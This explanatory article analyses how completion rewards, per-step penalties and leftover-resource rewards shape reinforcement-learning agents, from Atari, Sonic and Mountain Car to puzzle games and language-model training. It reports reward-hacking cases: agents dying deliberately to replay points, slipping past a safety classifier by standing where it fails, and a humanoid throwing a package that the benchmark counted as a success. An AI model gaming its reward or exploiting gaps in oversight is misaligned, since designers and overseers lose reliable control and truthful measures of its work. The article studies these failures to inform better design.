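A per-step penalty can replace the completion reward if it stops only when the agent reaches the goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave agents the same negative reward on every step until they reached the goal. Several kinds of physical robot learned from camera images under this reward, in experiments that took nearly 200 hours of robot time. For this to work, the untrained policy had to reach the goal often enough by chance, and the researchers recommend tuning the time limit.

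Without that early luck, penalties can stop learning entirely. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compared rewards that give the same return at different times. In the version with penalties, every type of network stayed at zero success unless the agent received an exploration bonus. *RLVP* (2026) found that language-model agents' task success also fell to zero in every run when penalties were the only reward.

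### When staying alive is worth more than winning

A positive reward for each step can make finishing a loss. Suppose the agent receives 0.1 per step instead of paying it, with C still at 5, the goal 100 steps away and a time limit of 1,000 steps. Without discounting, finishing scores 10 + 5 = 15 and surviving until the limit scores 100. With γ = 0.99, the scores are 8.1 and 9.9, so surviving is still better. To make finishing worthwhile, C has to exceed what the agent would have earned after the finish, which is

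0.1 × γ / (1 − γ) = 9.9.

This threshold is the same at any distance from the goal, as long as the time limit is far away. The survival reward in Zhai and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment created the same incentive.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports both problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In the methods it examines, a classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that looks like the expert's. One common formula for this reward never gives a negative value, and another never gives a positive one. The end of an episode implicitly has a value of zero, so any ending forfeits future reward under the first formula and avoids future penalties under the second.

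Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate a reward of about 0.3 for the move to state 2 and 0.477 for the move to the goal. Going back from state 2 to state 1 gives roughly nothing, because the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert is worth

0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77.

An agent that goes back once before finishing gets

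0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06.

The move to the goal gives the largest single reward, but the agent still gets a higher return by departing from the expert it is supposed to copy. Going back and forth forever would give a return of about 15. The detour increases the return unless the reward for the first move is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending is no longer automatically worth zero. A designer who writes the rewards by hand can do something similar by adding the value of the lost survival rewards, 9.9 in the example above, to the completion reward.

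*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. These biases can also make an algorithm look better than it is. If the task is to stay upright, for example, an agent that receives any positive reward per step may do well without having learned anything from the expert.

*DERAIL* (2020) offers a quick test based on Kostrikov and colleagues' work. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every step gives +1, so the agent should keep alternating, and in the other every step gives −1, so it should end the episode. An algorithm with a built-in bias does well on one version and badly on the other.

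### Dying to replay a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that agents were already known to find. The agent lets itself be killed at a precise moment on Level 1, which makes it repeat part of that level. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

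The agent's limited skill is part of the cause. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck, which suggests that Level 2 is worth more to anyone who can play it. But an agent that keeps dying on Level 1 gets little practice on Level 2. A completion reward for Level 1 could make finishing the level worthwhile if it exceeded the points the agent gains by replaying.

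Saunders and colleagues instead tried to stop the agent from dying on Level 1. A person watched the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked dangerous moves, and an image classifier learned to take over. With an early version of the classifier, deaths were rare for the first 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier presumably failed to recognise the danger because that position looked different from its training examples. Correcting mistakes in the examples and retraining the classifier cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for agents without oversight.

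They also tried a penalty for dying that was 15,000 points larger than the best return the agent had achieved, so replaying levels could never make up for a death. The agent died less often, but its death rate did not appear to be falling to zero, and it sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly. They investigated a similar failure in Pong, where the agent seemed to forget how bad the penalised action was and had to learn it again. Making failure unprofitable therefore changes the best policy, but the agent may not keep to it.

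### The Sonic reward

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) combined progress and completion rewards in a benchmark built from 58 levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games. The player has to get from the left of a level to a point further right. An episode ends when the player reaches that point, loses a life or uses up 4,500 steps, about five minutes of play.

The progress reward is proportional to the horizontal distance from the start, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 in total. Moving left takes reward away again. The completion reward would be 1,000 for an instant finish and falls steadily to zero at 4,500 steps, so an agent that finishes at step t scores

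9,000 + 1,000 × (1 − t/4,500).

| Finish | Progress | Completion | Total | Completion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instantly (impossible) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Step 500 | 9,000 | 889 | 9,889 | 9.0% |
| Step 1,500 | 9,000 | 667 | 9,667 | 6.9% |
| Step 3,000 | 9,000 | 333 | 9,333 | 3.6% |
| Step 4,500 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 0% |

The completion reward accounts for at most a tenth of the score, but the agent still has no reason to avoid finishing. Running back and forth gains it nothing, because each move left cancels a move right. Losing a life carries no penalty, but there is also no per-step penalty that the agent could escape by dying. The completion reward in effect adds 0.22 points for each unused step, but only if the agent reaches the goal.

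The drawback is that an agent loses few points by stopping just short of the goal. An agent that covers 99 per cent of the level still earns 8,910 points. A researcher who looks only at the average score could easily miss the difference between an agent that nearly always finishes and one that gets close to the end without finishing.

Nichol and colleagues note that discounting may prevent agents from using the completion reward. One of their learning algorithms, PPO, used γ = 0.99. For an agent that finishes at step 1,500, the completion reward of 667 is worth about 0.0002 points at the start, while the progress rewards, at 6 points per step, are worth about 600. The completion reward starts to matter only near the end of the episode. Discounting itself gives this agent a reason to hurry, since running twice as fast would nearly double the discounted value of its progress.

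Some levels require the player to go back. In one part of Labyrinth Zone, a typical human player spends 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, going left and then returning to their previous furthest point. The standard reward penalises moving left, so Nichol and colleagues trained their agents on a modified reward, given only when an agent got further than it had before. They report a sizeable improvement.

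Under the modified reward, the agent loses nothing by going back, but it still gets no signal about when to do so. At γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps only 5 per cent of its value, and one 450 steps away only 1 per cent. The best learning method averaged 3,128 points across the test levels, compared with 7,438 for people. On one level, all three Rainbow runs ended training at exactly 867.2 points, less than a tenth of the way through, presumably in front of the same obstacle. A larger completion reward would have made no difference on such levels, because the agents never got far enough to receive it.

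### Very large rewards and noisy estimates

Making C large enough to get past every threshold can add a lot of noise to the agent's returns. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in one episode out of ten. The completion reward then varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3 if C = 10, and 300 if C = 1,000. Suppose the agent is comparing two routes with this same chance of success, one of which earns an extra progress reward of 1. To bring the standard error of the estimated difference down to 1, it needs about 18 episodes on each route when C = 10 and about 180,000 when C = 1,000. Methods that estimate the value of each state can reduce this noise, but the small rewards remain hard to detect next to the large one.

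A larger completion reward C does not make the effect of finishing harder to detect, because that effect grows as fast as the noise. In Zhai and colleagues' 4-Door grid, which had no random events, the larger C even led to a shorter path.

Large rewards cause a further problem for neural networks. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that in many algorithms the size of each update grows in proportion to the return, so settings that suit one scale of reward may fail on another. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) found that, for an agent trained on raw Atari scores, the typical update size varied across games by a factor of more than a million. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that agents trained on many games at once with raw scores learned nothing on at least half of them.

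### Clipping and normalisation

DQN, a widely used method that combines Q-learning with a neural network, deals with this by clipping rewards. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1, so the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

Clipping can undo a careful choice of C. In the earlier example of a loop worth 9.5 and a goal 100 steps away, a completion reward of 100 is worth 37 at the start, so finishing is better. Clipping cuts that reward to 1, which is worth 0.37 at the start, and the best policy is then to loop for ever. If every reward is at least 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect as many rewards as possible, regardless of their size. Saunders and colleagues had the same problem in Space Invaders, where clipping prevented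 them from setting a penalty larger than the agent's return.

Reward clipping suits many Atari games because a good player collects many rewards. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping gave a significantly higher average score than the alternatives it tested, but the effect varies with the game. In Time Pilot, an agent trained without clipping learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level.

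That agent used Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards unchanged but rescales the values the network has to predict to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer to keep its existing predictions the same. Across Atari games, update sizes varied by less than a factor of 100 with Pop-Art, compared with nearly 10,000 with clipping.

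Rescaling keeps the agent's updates to a manageable size but does not change the ratio between C and the other rewards. If C = 1,000 leads to a standard deviation of 300, rescaling turns a progress reward of 1 into about 0.003. Scaling by a constant also preserves the ratio. Nichol and colleagues multiplied the Sonic rewards by 0.005 for PPO, which turned 9,000 and 1,000 into 45 and 5. A designer who wants small rewards to influence the agent therefore has to choose a smaller C.

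### Any way of reaching the goal

A completion reward C is the same however the agent reaches the goal, and a larger C makes other rewards and penalties count for less. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for damaging a package, but handling it roughly enough to damage it raises the chance of delivery by 1 percentage point. With C = 10, rough handling gains an average of 0.1 points from deliveries and loses 1 for the damage. With C = 1,000, it gains 10 and still loses only 1, so the robot does better by damaging the package. Discounting adds to the effect by favouring faster completion. With C = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, an agent ten steps from the goal gains about 9 points by saving one step.

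In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding an agent mainly for an object's arrival may teach it to throw the object. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises the reward function, produced a humanoid that threw the package, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Eureka revises its rewards using numerical results such as the success rate, which look the same whether the humanoid pushes or throws.

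Lee and colleagues' system splits the instruction into smaller steps, and a model that can interpret video checks whether the agent carries out each one. On four humanoid tasks, its agents succeeded about as often as Eureka's and followed the instructions more closely. Another AI model judged instruction-following, also from video, so the training method and the test may miss some of the same mistakes.

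### Experiments on the size of the reward

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the size of the completion reward while keeping the rest of the reward fixed. The most detailed is *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), by Selder, Kristensson and colleagues. They trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display, within four seconds. The agent lost reward according to its finger's distance from the correct button and received a completion reward for pressing it. Some versions also penalised effort.

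With a completion reward of 0 or 0.25, the finger approached the button, but the agent usually failed to press it. Without the effort penalty, all the larger values tested (0.5, 8, 50 and 100) gave a success rate of 100 per cent. Pressing the correct button starts the next trial, which brings a new distance cost that the agent can postpone by hovering. The smallest rewards may have been too small to outweigh that cost, or they may have been harder to learn from.

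Above the threshold, the size of the completion reward mainly affected training speed. Training converged after 12 million steps with a reward of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. The paper leaves it unclear whether the agents in this comparison also had the distance cost. A completion reward 200 times the smallest successful one still worked, so a designer has a lot of room for error in this task.

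A larger completion reward did not help agents that had no distance cost to guide them. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same task, removed the distance cost and tried completion rewards of 1, 8 and 50. All three gave the same success rate, at most 25 per cent. With a completion reward and an effort penalty but no distance cost, the arm did not move at all.

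The results changed when the agent could receive the reward repeatedly. In a second task, the finger had to follow a moving target, and the agent received the reward at every step the finger stayed inside it. Values from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a value of 8 led to less accurate tracking than training without the reward. Selder and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a repeatable reward small. If earning the reward ends the trial, they suggest raising it when the agent reaches the target without completing the task and lowering it when training takes too long.

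*Reward-Zero* (2026) tested a much narrower range, with completion bonus scales of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The bonus comes from comparing language embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, and the agent can receive it during the episode as well as at the end. The 0.1 scale gave the most reliable results, but it was also the default, so the researchers may have tuned other settings to suit it.

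## Rewards for unspent resources, and hoarding

A completion reward has to outweigh whatever the agent can earn without finishing, and a leftover reward given whether or not the agent finishes raises that amount with every unit the agent keeps. Leftover rewards can also distort the behaviour of an agent that is trying to finish, because it has to weigh how much a spare unit of fuel would improve its chance of reaching the goal against the reward for keeping it. This trade-off is simple to calculate, but there is very little direct evidence that it makes trained agents hoard.

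### When a unit is worth spending

Suppose an agent holds L units near the end of a task and will finish with probability q if it keeps them all. Spending one unit raises that probability to q + Δ. With an ungated leftover reward, the agent's expected return is

qC + λL if it keeps the unit, and (q + Δ)C + λ(L − 1) if it spends it.

Spending is therefore better only if

ΔC > λ.

With a gated reward, the two returns become q(C + λL) and (q + Δ)(C + λ(L − 1)), so spending is better only if

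Δ(C + λ(L − 1)) > qλ.

The left side is larger than before because finishing now also brings the reward for the remaining units. The right side is smaller because the agent would have received the reward for the extra unit only with probability q. A gated agent therefore spends whenever an ungated one would, and in some other cases too.

The table gives the expected returns for C = 10, λ = 1 and L = 5.

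| q | Δ | Ungated, keep | Ungated, spend | Gated, keep | Gated, spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 10 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 7.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 14 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.3 |

In the first row, the ungated agent hoards the unit while the gated agent spends it. In the second row, both agents hoard, although spending the unit would cut the risk of failure from 10 per cent to 5. The gated agent is already likely to receive the reward for its leftover units, so the gate hardly reduces the expected reward that the agent gives up by spending one.

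With these rewards, the ungated agent spends a unit only if doing so adds more than 10 percentage points to its chance of finishing. The gated agent's threshold rises with its existing chance of finishing, from 0.7 points at q = 0.1 to 3.6 at q = 0.5 and 6.4 at q = 0.9. The threshold falls as the stock grows, because an agent with more units has more to gain from finishing. At q = 0.5, it is 5 points for an agent with one unit left and 1.7 for an agent with 20.

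In the ungated case, λ/C is the reduction in the chance of finishing that the designer will accept to save one unit. If the designer would want the agent to spend a unit for a gain of 2 percentage points, λ has to be below 0.2 when C is 10. In the courier's base case, λ is 0.1, so the threshold is 1 point. If a unit of fuel really is worth that much, an agent that saves it when spending it would gain less than 1 point is making the trade the designer asked for. The agent is hoarding only if the designer cares only about finishing or values a unit of fuel at less than λ.

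Spending a single unit often achieves nothing by itself. The courier has to burn 12 units to reach the exit, and the first 11 are wasted if it stops there. For a plan that uses n units, the conditions become ΔC > nλ without the gate and Δ(C + λ(L − n)) > qnλ with it. At λ = 2 the first condition fails, so the ungated courier stays at square 0. With the gate, the courier cannot finish unless it drives, so the right side of the second condition is zero. Without a progress reward, the gated courier scores 26 for delivering and nothing for staying, and delivering remains the best policy however large λ is.

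The gate has a drawback if leftover units are valuable even after a failure, as fuel and electricity are. A gated agent that is unlikely to finish loses almost nothing by using up its stock, so it will use a unit to improve its chances even slightly. It will also waste units once it can no longer finish. The time bonus in the Sonic benchmark is gated, which suits a game where unused seconds are worthless to a player who has lost.

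### Leftover rewards, charges and potentials

An ungated leftover reward acts as a penalty for each unit used. Without discounting, it is also equivalent to a shaping reward whose potential is λ times the stock, provided that the final potential is not subtracted at the end of the episode. The table shows this for the courier at λ = 2, leaving out its other rewards.

| Policy | Reward for leftover fuel | Charge for each move | Charge, then repayment at the end |
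|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the exit | 16 | −24 | −24 − 16 = −40 |
| Park at square 9 | 22 | −18 | −18 − 22 = −40 |
| Park at square 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 − 40 = −40 |

The first two columns always differ by 40, so they rank the policies in the same order. In the last column, the fuel is a proper potential, which has to return to zero when the episode ends, so the courier loses 40 whatever it does and has no reason to save fuel.

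A leftover reward therefore changes the optimal policy only because the agent keeps the reward. A designer who wants thrift has to give up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, and has to choose λ with the spending conditions in mind.

With discounting, leftover rewards and charges are no longer equivalent. An agent receives a leftover reward at the end, along with the completion reward, so discounting shrinks both equally. A charge is subtracted as soon as the agent uses the unit, so it isn't discounted at the time of the decision. Suppose C = 10, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and a unit spent 200 steps before the end raises the chance of finishing by 5 percentage points. At the time of the decision, the improvement is worth 0.05 × 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.067. The lost leftover reward is worth 0.1 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.013, so the agent spends the unit. An immediate charge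 would subtract 0.1, so the agent would keep the unit. Replacing a leftover reward with an equal charge can therefore cause hoarding early in long episodes.

### Charging for fuel before the agent has found the goal

The spending conditions assume that the agent can estimate how much a unit of the resource would help it. At the start of training, the agent has rarely or never finished, so its estimate of Δ is close to zero for every use of the resource. But it can learn from any episode how much reward it loses by spending. Hoarding is therefore likely to be worst early in training, and an agent that stops spending may never learn that spending would have helped it finish.

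The standard example is *Mountain Car Continuous*, a test environment in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium collection. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. At each step, the agent chooses a force *a* between −1 and 1 and receives a penalty of 0.1 × *a*². Reaching the flag gives a reward of 100, and the episode stops after 999 steps.

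Without discounting, any run that reaches the flag scores higher than standing still, despite the fuel penalty. A car that pushes at full force until it reaches the flag on the last step scores 100 − 99.9 = 0.1, and a car that never moves scores 0. Among runs that miss the flag, however, the one that uses the least fuel scores best. An untrained agent that picks its force uniformly at random for a whole episode loses about 33 points. Halving every push reduces the loss to about 8, and not pushing at all reduces it to zero. To average more than a stationary car, the random agent would have to reach the flag in roughly a third of its episodes.

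The environment's original documentation, *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that takes too long to reach the target will learn not to move and will then never find it.

Discounting can make a slow success worse than staying still. If a car pushes at full force for 300 steps before it reaches the flag, then at γ = 0.99 the reward of 100 is worth 5 at the start, while the discounted fuel penalty is 9.5. At this discount factor, a full-force run has to reach the flag within about 240 steps to be better than staying still.

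*GEP-PG* (2018) measured how often agents got past this obstacle. It tested DDPG, a method that trains neural networks to choose continuous actions. DDPG reached the flag within 50,000 steps in 22 per cent of 1,000 trials with random noise added to its actions, and in 42 per cent of another 1,000 with noise added to the network's parameters instead. The study also tested a method that ignores the task's reward and explores by aiming for varied outcomes, such as different positions and amounts of energy used. This method reached the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, usually while its policies were still essentially random.

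An agent that ignores the fuel penalty can therefore climb the hill easily. *GEP-PG* attributes DDPG's failures to a deceptive reward, which steers the policy in the wrong direction until the agent finds the flag. Comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the fuel penalty, because they also explore differently. An agent that tries a whole random policy may push consistently in the direction it is already moving, while random noise on each action tends to cancel out. Testing DDPG with and without the penalty would have been a cleaner experiment.

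The size of the penalty also matters. In its Mountain Car experiments, *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes a penalty of a² per step, ten times the Gymnasium rate. At that rate, a car that pushes at full force for more than 100 steps scores less than a stationary one, even if it reaches the flag. The paper notes an apparent suboptimal solution in which the car stays at the bottom of the valley.

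One potential used in the study was the car's horizontal position plus 2. On Gymnasium's track, this would rise by only about 0.95 between the middle of the valley and the flag, which is less than the penalty for one full-force step. It would also fall whenever the car backed up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. The study's other potential gives a reward for pushing in the direction of travel, which is closer to what the car has to do.

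Even after the agent has found the flag, the fuel penalty still favours weaker pushes. The best policy uses just enough force to get over the hill, and a slightly weaker one loses the whole 100 points. *GEP-PG* calls this a gradient cliff. An agent that is learning to save fuel can gain a little reward each time it reduces its force, then lose the 100 points with the next small reduction.

Subtracting the fuel penalty only when the agent reaches the flag would remove the early pressure to stand still, because every failed run would score 0 and every successful one at least 0.1. The agent would still have to find the flag without guidance.

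### Paying for a stock and paying for gains

Designers sometimes reward an agent for resources because collecting them is a sign of progress. They can do this in three ways, which affect spending differently.

| The designer pays for | When a unit arrives | When the agent spends it | If the agent holds it at the end | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final stock | 0 | 0 | +λ | Hoarding |
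| Every change in the stock | +λ | −λ | 0 | Hoarding |
| Gains only | +λ | 0 | 0 | Repeated collection |

Without discounting, rewarding the final stock gives the same total reward as rewarding every change in stock, apart from a constant for the starting stock. In both cases, each unit the agent uses lowers its total reward by λ. If the designer rewards only gains, using a unit doesn't reduce the reward the agent has already received. The agent may then repeatedly lose and regain the same resource, as happened with the healing reward in Pokémon Red.

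Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used both gains and changes in a single reward function. It trained OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. Players in this game earn gold to buy items and use mana, a kind of energy, to cast spells. The published reward table includes these entries:

| Event | Reward |
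|---|---|
| Winning | 5 |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit |
| Spending gold on items without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit |
| Change in mana | 0.75 × the change as a share of the hero's maximum |

The values for winning and gaining gold match those that Zhai and colleagues cite. According to a note in the table, the agent keeps the reward for gaining gold even if it later spends or loses the gold. A hero that collects 2,000 gold therefore earns a reward of 12 and can earn another 1.2 by spending it. If the designers had instead rewarded the hero's stock of gold at the same rate, the hero would have lost 12 by spending 2,000 gold, more than twice the reward for winning.

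The gold rewards illustrate a sensible design, but they do not test whether it prevents hoarding, because OpenAI Five did not decide what to buy. A hand-written program bought items from a set list, which the designers varied at random during training, and replaced consumable items as the agent used them up.

The agent did control its spells, and it loses reward when it uses mana to cast them. At the start of a game, a spell that takes a fifth of a hero's mana lowers the reward by 0.15. The agent regains this reward as the mana recovers, so if recovery takes a minute, the net loss after discounting is about 0.05. The penalty also shrinks during the game, because the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, using a fifth of the mana lowers the reward by only 0.03, while the reward for a win is still 5.

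The finished agent did not seem to hoard. Berner and colleagues report, based on comments by human players, that it used up resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people do, since people tend to save them in case a better opportunity comes along. The researchers caution that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped rewards probably influenced it.

They did not test the agent with only the mana reward removed. In a smaller experiment they removed all the intermediate rewards, and the agent still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, though it needed much more training. They describe their rewards as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping and state that its guarantees do not apply. One reason the guarantees do not apply is that the reward for gold is not taken back.

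### Two rewards for Lily's Garden

Moves are the limited resource in many puzzle games. Lily's Garden, a mobile game by Tactile Games, gives the player a fixed number of moves to clear certain items from a board. Tapping a group of two or more pieces of the same colour removes it. Groups of five or more create power pieces, which can clear a whole row or area. The studio wanted agents that could play new levels and estimate their difficulty before release.

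Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, gave their agent 0.05 for each item, 1 for completing the level and −0.1 for each move. An invalid tap, which leaves the board unchanged, brought a penalty of 0.5. They did not impose the game's move limit during training, because designers often change it and the charge already encouraged the agent to hurry. For a typical level with 50 items and 25 moves, they calculated an expected return of

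50 × 0.05 − 25 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.

The item rewards and the charge for moves cancel, leaving the completion reward. A move pays for itself if it clears two items.

This penalty is ungated, but it gives the agent no reason to hoard moves, because the only way to avoid making one is to tap somewhere invalid, which is penalised five times as heavily. In some training runs, the agent still got stuck repeating the same invalid tap. This was a failure of training, although it could look like a refusal to use moves, because the reward made repeating an invalid tap one of the worst things the agent could do. Restarting the level after 100 steps broke the pattern and made training far more stable.

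By 2024 the researchers had changed the reward. Kristensen and Burelli (2024), in *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games*, describe an agent that earned 0.1 for each goal item, 0.8 for completing the level and 0.1 for each combination of power pieces. On completion it also received

max(−0.8, 0.05 × (M − n)),

where M is the move limit and n is the number of moves it used. This is a gated leftover reward that turns into a penalty once the agent exceeds the limit. The agent could use up to 100 moves, while the average limit was 42.

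The next table and the calculations after it are arithmetic on this reward, without discounting. They show which behaviour the reward favours, but neither paper reports that an agent behaved this way. The table assumes a limit of 42 moves and omits the rewards for items and combinations.

| Moves used | Moves left | Reward or penalty for moves | Total with the completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
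| 32 | 10 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| 42 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 52 | −10 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 58 | −16 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 100 | −58 | −0.8 | 0 |

Once the agent is 16 moves over the limit, the penalty cancels the completion reward and stops growing. The agent still earns 0.1 for each remaining item, so it has some reason to finish, but no reason to finish soon.

The floor does prevent a worse problem. Without it, once an agent was more than 18 moves over the limit, the penalty for completing the level would exceed the combined reward for completion and the last item. The penalty applies only on completion, so the agent would do better to leave that item on the board until the episode ended.

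The reward for a combination can outweigh the penalty for the extra moves it takes. Until the agent reaches the floor, each extra move reduces its reward by 0.05, so a combination it doesn't need still gains it a net 0.05 if it takes one extra move, breaks even at two and loses reward at three. For the same reason, the agent may hold back a power piece that would be useful now if it can combine it with another later. Past the floor, extra moves no longer reduce the reward, so every combination is worth making, however many moves it takes.

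An agent that is good at combinations could gain by going past the floor on purpose. Finishing exactly at a limit of 42 gives 0.8 for completion. If the agent instead leaves one item until move 100, it gives up the 0.8 but has 58 more moves to make combinations. Nine combinations, or about one every six moves, would more than make up the loss. A player who tried this would run out of moves long before move 100.

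### Judging difficulty from an agent's moves

The two agents differed widely from human players. In 2020, Kristensen and Burelli trained each agent on five levels and tested it on those and six others. Their baseline agent completed levels more often than random play did, but after level 2 it completed both familiar and new levels less often than people did. Other versions did better, but none was consistent, and some took fewer moves than people on one level and more on another.

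The researchers suspected that the reward was partly to blame. The penalty for one invalid tap equalled the reward for ten items, so the agent learned to avoid invalid taps first and to go after items second. It made mostly valid moves but still failed many levels. The penalty seems to have distorted learning, though not by making the agent hoard.

The 2024 agent consistently outperformed most players. This can't be attributed to the change of reward, because Kristensen and Burelli also trained a separate agent for each level instead of one for many. They took several measurements at the point in training when the agent needed the fewest moves, so these would miss any wasteful play before or after it. The agent did about equally well on easy and medium levels, so its results did not clearly distinguish the two.

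A playtesting agent has to find a level about as hard as people do, although a stronger agent is better for most other purposes. The number of moves it uses matters as well as whether it succeeds. Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli (2021), in *Statistical Modelling of Level Difficulty in Puzzle Games*, studied how many moves human players needed on 4,000 levels of Lily's Garden. The data stop at the move limit, because a player who runs out of moves has failed. The researchers fitted a curve to the data up to the limit and extended it further. If the curve is accurate, a designer can use it to predict how a different limit would change the share of attempts that succeed.

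An agent could supply such a curve for a level that nobody has played. If it uses three moves per game on combinations it doesn't need, the curve shifts three moves to the right. A designer who wanted half of all attempts to succeed would then set the limit three moves too high.

Rewarding leftover moves can mislead the designer even if the agent wastes none. A player only needs to finish within the limit, so ten spare moves are no better than one, but the 2024 reward adds 0.05 for each spare move and subtracts 0.05 for each move over the limit. Suppose a level has a limit of 30 moves. One method always takes 29 moves, and another takes 20 half the time and 36 the other half. The first method gives the agent a reward of 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. The second gives an average of 0.8 + (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.9, so the agent prefers it and finishes within the limit only half the time. The designer would conclude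 that the level is hard, even though a player using the first method would always win.

Despite such risks, data from the 2024 agent helped Kristensen and Burelli predict the average difficulty of levels for which their models had no player data. Only models that included the agent's results beat a constant guess. In one type of model, those results had five to six times as much influence as the level's features. The agent's lowest number of moves and its completion rate were among the most important, and both depend directly on how the agent values a move.

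### Birds left over

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot at targets protected by structures, and unused birds add to the score. *Angrier Birds* (2016) trained several learning algorithms on a simplified copy of the game. The score for a level counted the birds left, the beams and columns broken and the targets destroyed, with an extra penalty for losing.

A level in this version ends when either the targets or the birds run out. An agent that loses has therefore used all its birds, so it can collect the leftover reward only by winning, even though the reward formula doesn't require a win. The agent might still take a risky shot at the last target to save a bird, or delay hitting that target to break more beams, depending on how many points each is worth. But it can't earn the leftover reward by refusing to play, as the courier does at λ = 2.

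*Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) describes an agent that usually completed a level with one precise shot at a weak point. Across 21 levels, its total score was lower than those of three of four human players, so using few birds evidently did not guarantee the highest score. The agent was not hoarding, since it had no further use for the birds it saved. The result also does not show that points for unused birds influenced the agent's style, because a single accurate shot is the quickest way to win.

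Roohi and colleagues trained a playtesting agent for Angry Birds Dream Blast, a tile-matching game, with no reward for leftover resources but a small penalty for each move and a larger one for losing (*Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players*, 2021). They allowed it four times as many moves as a human player. The penalty for losing acts like a completion reward of the same size. If the penalty is K for losing and c for each move, an extra move is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of losing by more than c/K. The agent could also use boosters, special items that help clear the board, and it received no reward for saving them.

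### How much hoarding researchers have observed

None of these studies of playtesting agents and OpenAI Five reports a trained agent that held on to a resource it needed because the reward favoured saving it. The closest evidence comes from agents that failed to start. Selder and colleagues' simulated arm stayed still when it was penalised for effort but not for distance. *GEP-PG* recorded whether the Mountain Car agent reached the flag, so it is plausible, but only indirectly supported, that the agents that failed had learned to save fuel. In both tasks, finishing may well have been the best policy, and the agents had not discovered it.

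Showing that an agent hoards under its best policy requires a task where it can fail with units unspent and has already learned what those units do. Few of these games allow that. Every valid tap in Lily's Garden uses up a move, a lost level in the simplified Angry Birds ends only when the birds are gone, and a script spent OpenAI Five's gold. The lack of reported hoarding in these games is therefore weak evidence that leftover rewards are safe elsewhere. The spending conditions follow from the definition of return, but none of these studies both varied λ and counted the units that agents still held when they failed.

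## The same rewards in the training of language models

A language model that reasons before it answers can always save tokens by stopping earlier. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to solve mathematics problems, write code and operate websites, with versions of progress, completion and leftover-resource rewards.

| In a game | In the training of a language model |
|---|---|
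| State | The prompt and everything written so far |
| Action | The next token, or the next step of reasoning |
| Episode | One answer, or one attempt at a longer task |
| Progress reward | A score for a reasoning step, or for a milestone in the task |
| Completion reward | A reward for a correct final answer or a passed test |
| Leftover reward | A reward for using fewer tokens, or fewer calls to tools such as a search engine |

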